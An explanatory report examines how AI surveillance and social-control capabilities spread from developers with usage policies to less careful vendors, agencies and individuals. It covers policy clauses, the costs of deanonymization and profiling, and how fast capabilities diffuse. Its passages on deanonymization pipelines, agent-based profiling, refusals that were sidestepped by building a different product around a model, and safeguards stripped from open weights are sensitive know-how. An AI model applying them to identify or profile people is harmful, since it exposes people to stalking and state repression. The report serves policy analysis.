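# The Spread of AI Surveillance and Control Capabilities to Less Careful Developers and Users

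## What is spreading, and who counts as a careful developer

A large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can summarize who is angry and about what, whether a retailer gives it ten thousand customer complaints or an interior ministry gives it ten thousand posts about a protest.

AI systems also recognise faces, transcribe calls, translate messages and match a person's records across databases. Banks, shops and police forces use these functions for ordinary work, and governments use them against their critics. Some companies that build these systems restrict such uses, but the capabilities still reach developers, vendors, agencies and private individuals who accept no such limits. This spread affects public safety, political freedom, the economy and national security.

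A *surveillance capability* is the ability to collect, identify, link or interpret information about people to monitor them. *Social control* is the use of such information to deter, punish or steer what people say and do. Surveillance does not always lead to control. For example, a transport authority may film every passenger on a platform and never act on anything a passenger says. A technology is *dual-use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same function. The complaint summariser is dual-use in a strong sense because the retailer and the ministry use identical software, so an engineer could not remove the harmful use and keep the legitimate one. *Proliferation*, or diffusion, is the spread of a capability to actors who could not use it before. It occurs when a small-town police force becomes able to search a year of footage by face for the first time,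 but not when a capital's police force replaces its old face-search software.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and they concede that the word is contentious and political. This definition is hard to apply to surveillance, because the people conducting it are often authorized by a statute, a warrant or a ministerial order, and sincerely regard the outcome as good.

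### General-purpose models and finished systems

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks, including surveillance. Under *hosted access*, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send requests to it, so the developer can monitor use and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, or learned parameters, the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it without supervision. A *finished system* is a surveillance product that a vendor sells ready to run, with sensors, software, databases and support.

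*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six deployed systems, including the licence-plate readers of the American firm Flock Safety, live facial-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. It found that democracies and autocracies share features that enable authoritarian practices, though the researchers had expected these to differ significantly between regimes. The shared features, which appear in varying combinations, are police use of centralised government records, rules too weak to deter misuse, human oversight that users ignore in practice, and data that single out vulnerable groups. The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough English-language documentation existed, so it cannot show how common these features are. Most of them concern the databases and the agency around the software, which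 a general-purpose model lacks until someone supplies them.

Models and systems also leave different kinds of evidence. A finished system leaves procurement notices and cameras on poles, and Sania and colleagues could work partly from procurement records. Use of a hosted model leaves logs with the developer or its cloud partner, and use of an open-weight model may leave no trace outside the user's machine. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a count of camera exports how many agencies use language models to read messages.

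### What a careful developer commits to

A *careful developer* is an AI developer that publishes limits on surveillance uses and takes steps to enforce them. Care is a matter of degree, and a company's nationality does not determine how careful it is.

The written part is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds the customer through the terms of service or, for an open-weight model, through the licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the website ConductAtlas lists as effective from 12 November 2026, also describes how the company enforces the list. A safeguards team runs detection and monitoring, and the company may warn a suspected violator or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Customers may not open a second account to get round a ban, resell access through unauthorised routes or provide it in breach of the company's rules on supported regions. Google's help page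 for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated detection and human review.

Anderljung and Hazell distinguish restrictions on use, which limit what anyone may do with a model, from restrictions on users, which keep particular people out. To restrict users, for instance, a developer can verify new customers' identities and check their names against sanctions lists. Both kinds of restriction generally depend on users accessing the model through a hosted service. Someone who has the weights can usually disable the safeguards, and with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this only required deleting a few lines of code.

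Publishing a list of prohibited uses is easier than enforcing it. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined ten leading developers in 2023. The center's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten disclosed what they prohibit, three disclosed how they enforce those prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. The figures are old for this industry and measure disclosure rather than enforcement, so a developer may have enforced its policy strictly without saying so, and outsiders had little means of telling.

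### The surveillance clauses

The large American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have published rules that differ considerably in scope. The example of the interior ministry and the protest posts is a fair test of those rules.

Anthropic has the most detailed clause. It forbids users to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether live or through previously collected data. Its examples include facial recognition and predictive policing. Users also may not build or improve tools for such surveillance, or identify content for a government to censor. A ministry that asked for the names of the protesters would breach several of these bans. It is less clear whether it could ask for only a chart of grievances by district, because Anthropic permits aggregated or anonymised analysis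 that does not serve a forbidden purpose. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) extends the ban on surveillance to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Such lines are difficult to draw, even for a company that wants to draw them. Anthropic's earlier rules on law enforcement included exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications, which sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were allowed. Anthropic rewrote the rules for this reason in September 2025 and said their substance had not changed.

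OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, disallow attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also prohibit face databases without the subjects' consent, "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and predictions of crime based solely on someone's traits or profile. Several of these bans resemble those in European Union law, which OpenAI summarises for its customers on a separate page. A public post criticising a minister is arguably not private information, so the general privacy clause might not cover the ministry's project. The ban on profiling people and "inferring sensitive attributes" would probably apply once the analyst began sorting authors by political opinion.

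The two companies differ most clearly on police use. Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. OpenAI accepts law enforcement and intelligence customers after review and approval, and requires human review of high-stakes actions.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a much shorter clause, which forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". On a natural reading, this covers the ministry's list of names. But Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, and a security ministry would claim that its list qualifies.

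Meta's restrictions on use differ between its open-weight models. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a ban on using the model to "violate the law or others' rights". Because this ban refers to the law, it offers the least protection where a government has made the surveillance legal. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Meta's release of a newer model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence and contains no list of forbidden uses. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, recommends Muse Glimmer for document analysis and for running locally to protect privacy. Running the model locally protects a lawyer's files from outsiders, but it also prevents Meta from seeing what a police department does with the model.

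### Special terms for governments

The public clauses are the terms for ordinary customers. All four companies allow for exceptions, and governments are the customers most likely to use them. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A 2025 version of its page on exceptions gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, but still prohibited domestic surveillance. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to send a detailed request if the Llama terms prohibit what they plan to do.

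OpenAI has explained its limits at the greatest length. It refuses to support "mass domestic surveillance" in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, and defines the term as a government's mass surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. The ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage people, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The principles do not prohibit intelligence operations or investigations in themselves. A programme authorised by a legislature and supervised by a court could therefore be allowed, and the definition does not cover people abroad.

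Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, the contract adds that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He has a point if the reported wording is accurate, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the exception for surveillance with appropriate oversight weakens the limit further.

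In 2018 Google pledged not to design or deploy technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It removed that wording on 4 February 2025. In the accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security (Fortune, 2025). In the new principles, Google promises due diligence to keep its work in line with what users want, its responsibilities to society, and generally recognised standards of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

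One weakness of the pledge was that Google never specified which norms it meant. The pledge covered Google's own conduct, while the clause against tracking people binds Google's customers and predates the change. After February 2025, Google still prohibited customers from monitoring people without consent, but it no longer had a published rule against building surveillance technology for a client.

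### Why care about one danger does not carry over to another

Large developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. These thresholds typically concern biological weapons and cyber attacks. One example is the point at which a model could seriously help someone make a pathogen.

A capability threshold is hard to draw for surveillance because it relies on summarising, translating and linking records, which are what most customers pay for. By contrast, evaluators can test whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen, and few customers would miss that skill. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities make sense when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction exists. Surveillance can be harmful enough to meet the second condition, but a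 targeted restriction may not exist. They list repressive domestic surveillance among the misuses of AI, but the remedy they mention is export control by democratic countries, not a change to the models.

Identity checks on users run into the same difficulty. Anthropic's real-time safeguards block some outputs, and it names two programmes through which customers can apply for looser safeguards, one for cyber work and one for the life sciences. Its policy names no such programme for surveillance. Verification is useful in biology because it distinguishes a vaccine laboratory from an impostor, but the dangerous user of surveillance may be a real police agency with a budget and a legal mandate, which would pass even a perfect identity check.

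Commercial incentives have the same effect. Nobody builds a business on selling pathogen designs, but governments are large and respectable customers for communications analysis. A developer can sincerely fear a pandemic and still regard an intelligence contract as public service. Conversely, a company may write a strict surveillance clause and then publish its model's weights, which leaves it almost no way to enforce the clause.

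Safety frameworks can still affect surveillance indirectly. The government exceptions Anthropic described in 2025 were offered only on models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. So an intelligence agency could get special terms only for the less dangerous models.

### The less careful actors

The most obvious group of less careful developers is those who publish a capable model without limits on surveillance, or with limits they do not try to enforce. This group includes people who train nothing from scratch, since anyone with modest skills can adapt an open-weight model and pass it on without the original safeguards.

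System integrators combine other companies' models with cameras, databases and a client's records. They answer to the client, and the original developer may not know they exist. Even a large reseller can offer a model under different terms from the developer's. TechRadar, citing OpenAI employees, reports that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which was not subject to OpenAI's ban on military use at the time. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval, but the usage policy still applies to it.

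State agencies have compulsory records and the power to arrest, which private actors mostly lack. Sania and colleagues found that systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight, and that when many bodies share a system, none of them is clearly responsible for it. An agency can be careless without malice, for example by buying a tool for one purpose and letting its staff use it for others.

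Workers depend on their employers for a wage, so their consent to being watched is a doubtful safeguard. The developers' rules allow employers some uses of AI to assess workers. OpenAI forbids inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic lets customers use its models to evaluate a worker's performance or behaviour if a qualified person reviews the result and the worker knows that AI was involved.

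Criminals and stalkers need far less than a state does. One identified face, one home address or one name behind an anonymous account may be enough for extortion or an assault. Anthropic's clause expressly bans unmasking or locating people in order to harass or harm them. But a stalker who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no account that Anthropic or anyone else could close.

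## How AI lowers the cost of watching and controlling people

Surveillance involves the same six steps whether a stalker is watching one person or a ministry is watching a million. The watcher collects information, identifies who it is about, links it to other records, infers facts missing from the records, ranks people by how interesting they are, and acts. AI makes some of these steps far cheaper and barely affects others.

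Large agencies often lacked the capacity to analyse the data they collected. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the American National Security Agency (NSA) set out to "collect it all" and gathered more than it could analyse. He adds that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches the footage. According to netaskari, in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, Chinese police also long held far more data than they could process, and a major effort to give them big-data analysis began in 2017. Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets, which is closer to the truth for reading and summarising than for the other steps.

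### Collection

Surveillance draws on messages, calls, camera footage, location histories and web pages. AI makes more of this material worth collecting, though it does not install cameras or break the encryption on chats. With transcription, translation and image recognition, an agency can search a phone call in a language none of its staff speak, or a year of footage that nobody had time to watch.

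An agency still needs sensors, storage and computing power. In 2025 the British government allocated an additional £330 million over four years to a fund for security technologies, which may include AI, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. An agency also needs the legal power to demand records or the money to buy them, as American agencies buy commercially available data.

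Data collection fails when people change their habits to avoid it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe citizens who leave their phones at home, use coded language or move from public posts to private chats. An interior ministry that reads only public posts about a protest will therefore learn less about people who take these precautions than about those who don't.

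### Identification

An agency identifies someone by comparing a face, a voice or an account with a reference set, such as a register of passport photographs. Without such a register, even excellent face-matching software cannot identify a stranger.

The open web can serve as the reference set for identifying people from their writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly, or 67% of the total, and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its guesses were right. It gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

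The researchers also built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarises each person's posts. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and retrieves the hundred accounts nearest to each profile. A second model chooses one or abstains, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an adapted version of an older statistical method found 0.1%. The comparison with the older method somewhat overstates the language models' advantage, because that method was designed for tables of film ratings, not free text.

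These rates are probably too high for people who are trying hard to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues concede that someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile may not care about anonymity, and that such profiles are easier to identify. The amount a person has written also matters a great deal, so a dissident who posts twice a year is a much harder target than one who has posted under the same pseudonym for a decade. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

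Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers of hosted models could block this use, because each step looks harmless on its own.

### Linking records

Linking joins records about one person that are stored in different places. AI can match them without a shared identity number, for instance by comparing biographical details or photographs. Even a trivial overlap between records can be enough. Ball notes that someone who connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount may have tied an anonymous account to a real name and a home address.

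*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of identifying someone by combining several pages, none of which is enough on its own. A student posts an acceptance email from a security conference with the name masked, and calls it a first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the poster's city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an AI agent can work out the student's name.

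Chen and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on 30 consenting computer scientists. It started with a name and an affiliation, searched the web and scored the results for relevance and novelty. It then read the promising pages and added, updated or deleted facts in a file that guided its next searches. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and human checkers judged 93% of them accurate. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct. A version of the agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes. The researchers put the cost at under $3 per person.

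The people profiled were academics, chosen because they leave unusually full public records, so the agent would find less about most people. At the agent's 93% accuracy, a file of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and an analyst would have to check the whole file to find them.

Refusals did little to stop the researchers' agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only about one request in 30 inside it, while Google's own research agent, running on the same model, refused every request. The protection seems to have come more from Google's product than from the model, and a user can largely avoid it by building a different product around the model.

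Government databases can be harder to join than web pages. The China Project's *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* summarises an investigation based on more than 76,000 Chinese government documents. Authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. Officials were still looking to buy technology to connect their local systems, and the investigators called the result "an unfinished patchwork". The documents end in May 2020, before today's language models. These models may make it easier to reconcile incompatible records, but they cannot make one agency share its files with another.

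### Inference, and the price of reading

Language models can infer personal information that someone never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred from this that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer each user's age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. After a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right in about 55% of cases, compared with 86% before. The researchers estimated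 that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched their own labels. They had dropped the labels they felt unsure about, and they did not check the labels with the Reddit users. The eight attributes did not include political opinion, which the interior ministry would most want to know and people under a repressive government have most reason to disguise.

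The fall in the cost of reading messages is easier to establish. The following example illustrates its scale using an assumed price, and is not an estimate of a real programme. Suppose 1 million people each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually charge by the token. At an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, using a model to read all 2.5 billion tokens would cost $250 a day. Human readers who spent five seconds on each of the 50 million messages would need about 69,400 hours, or about 8,700 eight-hour shifts.

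The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed price. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o agent used about 330,000 tokens per person. If that cost under $3, the price was at most about $9 per million tokens, ninety times the assumed figure. At that price, the day's reading would cost about $22,500, still less than $3 for each human shift it replaces.

The sum does leave out a good deal:

- The model needs instructions and writes answers, and both use tokens. A 200-token instruction attached to every 50-token message would multiply the input by five, although an agency could save by sending messages in batches.
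- Voice messages and pictures need more processing than short texts.
- The agency has to obtain the messages, store them and know who sent them.
- Someone has to follow up on what the model finds.

The comparison with human readers can also mislead, because few agencies would employ 8,700 people to read the messages of a million. Without a model, they would search for keywords or read only the messages of known suspects. The main change is that a model can read messages that nobody would have read before.

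### Ranking, and the problem of rare targets

A ministry cannot question a million people, so it scores them by how suspicious they seem and flags those above a threshold. AI allows it to score the whole population instead of a list of suspects. The ministry still has to define what it is looking for, find enough reliable past cases to test the system, and have trained analysts review the flags.

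When real targets are rare, even a system with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1 million are real targets, and the system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900. It produces 99 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one flag in 11 is correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same argument with ten real threats in a million people and a system that is 99% accurate, which would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten threats. Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. If a better model cut the false-alarm rate in the illustration from 0.1% to 0.001%, it would flag only about ten innocent people. But it would be very hard to show that a system had reached that rate.

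Lermen and colleagues' study of anonymous accounts shows the difficulty. They report that their method can keep 90% precision and still find at least 9% of the people it could find, even when only one account in 10,000 has a match. This is as rare as 100 targets in a million people. They calculated precision with this formula:

Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. TPR is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share that it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which the system names someone anyway.

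The weak point in the 90% precision figure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which the researchers estimated from about 5,000 accounts. With true matches this rare, one wrong guess among those accounts would have limited precision to about a third, so the 90% figure requires that the system made none. Even with no errors in a test of that size, the true error rate could be one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2%. Predictions of dissent are even harder to test, because an analyst can check whether an account belongs to a certain engineer but not whether someone was going to join a protest.

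Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but is far less reliable for searching millions of ordinary people for unknown threats. Local officials may also supply false data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and inflating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

Such errors restrain an agency only to the extent that they harm the agency itself. Suppose an agency gains B from catching a real target and loses C each time it punishes an innocent person. In the illustration, acting on every flag catches 99 real targets and punishes 1,000 innocent people, so the agency benefits if 99 × B is greater than 1,000 × C, or if C is less than about a tenth of B. An accountable agency has a high C because it may face lawsuits, compensation claims and hostile press coverage after a wrongful arrest. It needs officers to check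 all 1,099 flags before it acts, and their time may cost far more than the software. An agency that accepts wrongful punishment has a C close to zero and can detain everyone on the list. Some wrongful arrests may even help it if it wants to frighten the public.

Even so, wrongly flagging people also does some harm to repressive governments. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it overwhelms the security services, creates grievances, and teaches people that obedience will not protect them. Steinert, writing on political imprisonment, argues that autocracies with poor information prefer to err on the side of repression, and that better information may help them tell real dissidents from supposed ones. If so, more accurate surveillance could reduce the number of innocent prisoners and also make governments better at finding their opponents.

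Dictators usually do not know how hostile each citizen is, so they cannot divide their resources well between repressing people and winning them over. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance eases this problem and lets dictators rely more on targeted repression.

### Action

AI usually changes this step least. A state can act on a list of names only if it has police to make arrests and somewhere to hold prisoners. In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government has repressed Uyghurs and other Muslims, Uyghurs have to scan their faces and identity cards at digital checkpoints. China Leadership Monitor notes that guards must staff all of these checkpoints, and that people are often the least reliable part of the system. A guard may fall asleep, or a police employee may sell surveillance data on the black market.

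The Chinese state also relies on people and groups outside the police. An interview in China Books Review (2024) describes party cells, neighbourhood committees and informants, whose number the interviewee estimates at up to 15 million. A government that buys Chinese cameras does not get these people and groups with them.

Acting against people takes much less effort when the punishment is digital. During the pandemic, China's health-code system gave people a colour that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or enter public places. In 2022, after depositors in Henan province lost access to their money in a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The officials could do this without arresting anyone, but only because the country had already built the system and made people depend on it.

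Human review is supposed to catch errors before the state acts on them, but checking every alert creates a backlog, and the agency loses much of the speed it paid for. Sania and colleagues' finding about ignored human oversight suggests that staff might instead approve alerts without checking them, which would let the errors through.

### Claimed powers and real ones

Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) write in *Global AI Ethics*, a review of social science research, that governments exaggerate their surveillance powers when they want to seem strong and play them down when they want to seem harmless. The American government overstated how many terrorist attacks the NSA's programmes had averted. According to Ball, when Congress asked for examples of success, the agency could show only that its system had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.

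Hagerty and Rubinov found similar exaggeration in China. Foreign and domestic audiences heard about a facial-recognition system that picked a suspect out of a concert crowd of 60,000. But the police's smart glasses could identify people only if they stood still for several seconds, and people sorted through photographs by hand to find the jaywalkers whose faces appeared on public billboards. Human Rights Watch's *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018) called the country's mass surveillance "more fearsome in theory than in practice", and quoted a police researcher who said there was more speculation about big data than use of it.

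Much of this evidence is from before 2021, and some of it now applies less. Language models have eased the shortage of analysis that frustrated those police forces, and face recognition has had years to improve. Other objections still apply. *The False Promise of the Surveillance State* (2020), an opinion piece in The American Interest, argues that understanding and using information takes transparent institutions and sound incentives, as well as equipment to collect it. Better models do not provide those institutions or incentives, and some recent buyers of finished systems have also been disappointed.

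Evidence about the most secretive users is thin. Privacy International believes that intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It inferred this from leaks, vague procurement notices and public statements, including boasts by the agencies' leaders. The boasts show that the agencies want people to think they use AI widely, but are much weaker evidence of how well it works.

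An exaggerated claim about surveillance can still change how people behave. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any time. People who believe that the state reads everything may censor themselves even if it reads almost nothing, which gives the state social control without the cost of surveillance. The bluff becomes harder to keep up when people see the system fail. Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept appearing in public without the required covering.

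## How capabilities leave the leading developers, and how fast

Chen and colleagues' profiling agents ran on models that Google and OpenAI host, so either company could have closed the researchers' accounts and stopped the work. A careful developer can stop such work only while nobody else has a model good enough to do it. Others can get one by training it themselves, downloading weights that a developer has released, training a model on a better model's answers, or stealing the better model's weights.

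### The falling cost of training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a short formula to explain why a developer cannot keep a capability to itself indefinitely:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computation to train a model. The function f_h gives the number of operations that money buys, which depends on the price of hardware. The function f_a gives the performance, p, that those operations produce, which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Performance is measurable, for example as accuracy on a test. A capability is what someone can do with the model, and it may appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level.

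Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved, about every nine months, the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The cost of training a model to that accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

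Any given AI development budget will buy higher performance next year than it does this year. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. If performance rises smoothly with spending, a developer who wants only this year's performance will also be able to reach it for less money. This is the *access effect*. The same improvement produces both effects. For example, a training method that lets a police contractor afford last year's capability also lets the leading developer reach a new one.

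The access effect can act quickly. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and better algorithms divide the necessary computation by g each year. After t years, the cost is $100 million / g^t. If g is 3, the cost after three years is $100 million / 27, or about $3.7 million. If g is 6, it is $100 million / 216, or about $0.46 million. If the computation a dollar buys also doubles every two years, cheaper chips divide the cost after three years by a further factor of about 2.8.

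| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after three years | Cost with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $12.5 million | $4.4 million |
| 3 times | $3.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 6 times | $0.46 million | $0.16 million |
| 10 times | $0.10 million | $0.035 million |

A contractor with $1 million to spend on computation would have to wait about 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.6 years if it rose sixfold each year. These estimates ignore cheaper chips and cover only the training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments cost extra, and Pilz and colleagues note that plenty of computation does not guarantee a powerful model without talented researchers.

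Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain from better algorithms vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times, based on a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.83 times, which is a doubling every eight months. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which fits these estimates, although it includes any savings on hardware.

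An agency that wants to read a million people's messages cares more about the price of running a model than the price of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looks only at open models, which removes some of the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline is a factor of about 3 each year.

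Some estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that the computation needed for a given capability may fall tenfold or more each year. It also warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counted only models that reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model, and estimated that the computation needed falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a computing cost of $100 million would fall to less than $500 in three years, so the figure is not credible as a long-run forecast.

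The 60-fold estimate of algorithmic progress may still be partly right for latecomers. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that 60 is too high and 3 too low, because the lower estimates count only a model's initial training and leave out distillation and later training, both of which a latecomer can use to catch up. The threefold figure is therefore probably too low for a developer who is free to copy.

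The formula's estimate may be too high for a developer with a small budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain may result from the growth of training runs, since some improvements help mainly at large scale. A contractor who trains small models would then benefit less from three years of progress than the formula implies. The performance effect is just as hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that used similar amounts of computation and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

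The leading developers keep spending more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A rival with a fixed budget can buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year because chips get cheaper, so the leaders' advantage multiplies by about 3.5 each year. The leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

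Pilz and colleagues expect a new capability to reach the largest spenders first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. A surveillance capability would pass from a company like Google to a police contractor and eventually to a stalker, by which time Google would have a better one.

### When a better model stops mattering

Google's better model does not help the stalker's victim if the stalker's model is good enough. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, levels beyond which further improvement adds little to a model's usefulness. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, the leader gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect still helps everyone else. In one of their examples, a weak language model used as a content filter may already catch most harmful phrases.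 The same could well be true of an interior ministry's filter for posts about a protest.

Some steps in surveillance are closer than others to the point where a better model would stop helping. Transcription and translation of widely spoken languages are probably close to it, because an analyst looking for relevant calls can work with an imperfect transcript. A better model could help more with dialects and coded speech.

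Face matching may have reached a performance ceiling for only some uses. Pilz and colleagues cite error rates as low as one in a thousand on visa photographs, which is good enough for a border gate that compares one traveller with one passport. But if a police force compared a face in a crowd with a register of a million people, a false-match rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand wrong names. Street camera images are also poorer than passport photographs.

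AI models have limited room to improve at inferring facts about people from their posts. In Staab and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4's first guesses were already right 85.5% of the time, and some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because some posts contain no clue to a fact such as the person's income. By contrast, Lermen and colleagues' system found fewer than half of the matching accounts at 99% precision, and a better model might well unmask many of the rest.

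The leading developers have no proven advantage that others could copy in ranking people by how likely they are to rebel. A better model also adds little to the last step, taking action.

A better model is most likely to keep its value in long investigations. Suppose a ministry wants to know who finances a protest movement. An agent would have to follow payments through several companies, drop false leads and remember after hundreds of steps why it had looked at a particular account. An early error can make all the later work useless.

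The best evidence on long tasks comes from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on this network and on 70 shorter tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the shorter tasks. On the long attack, it kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

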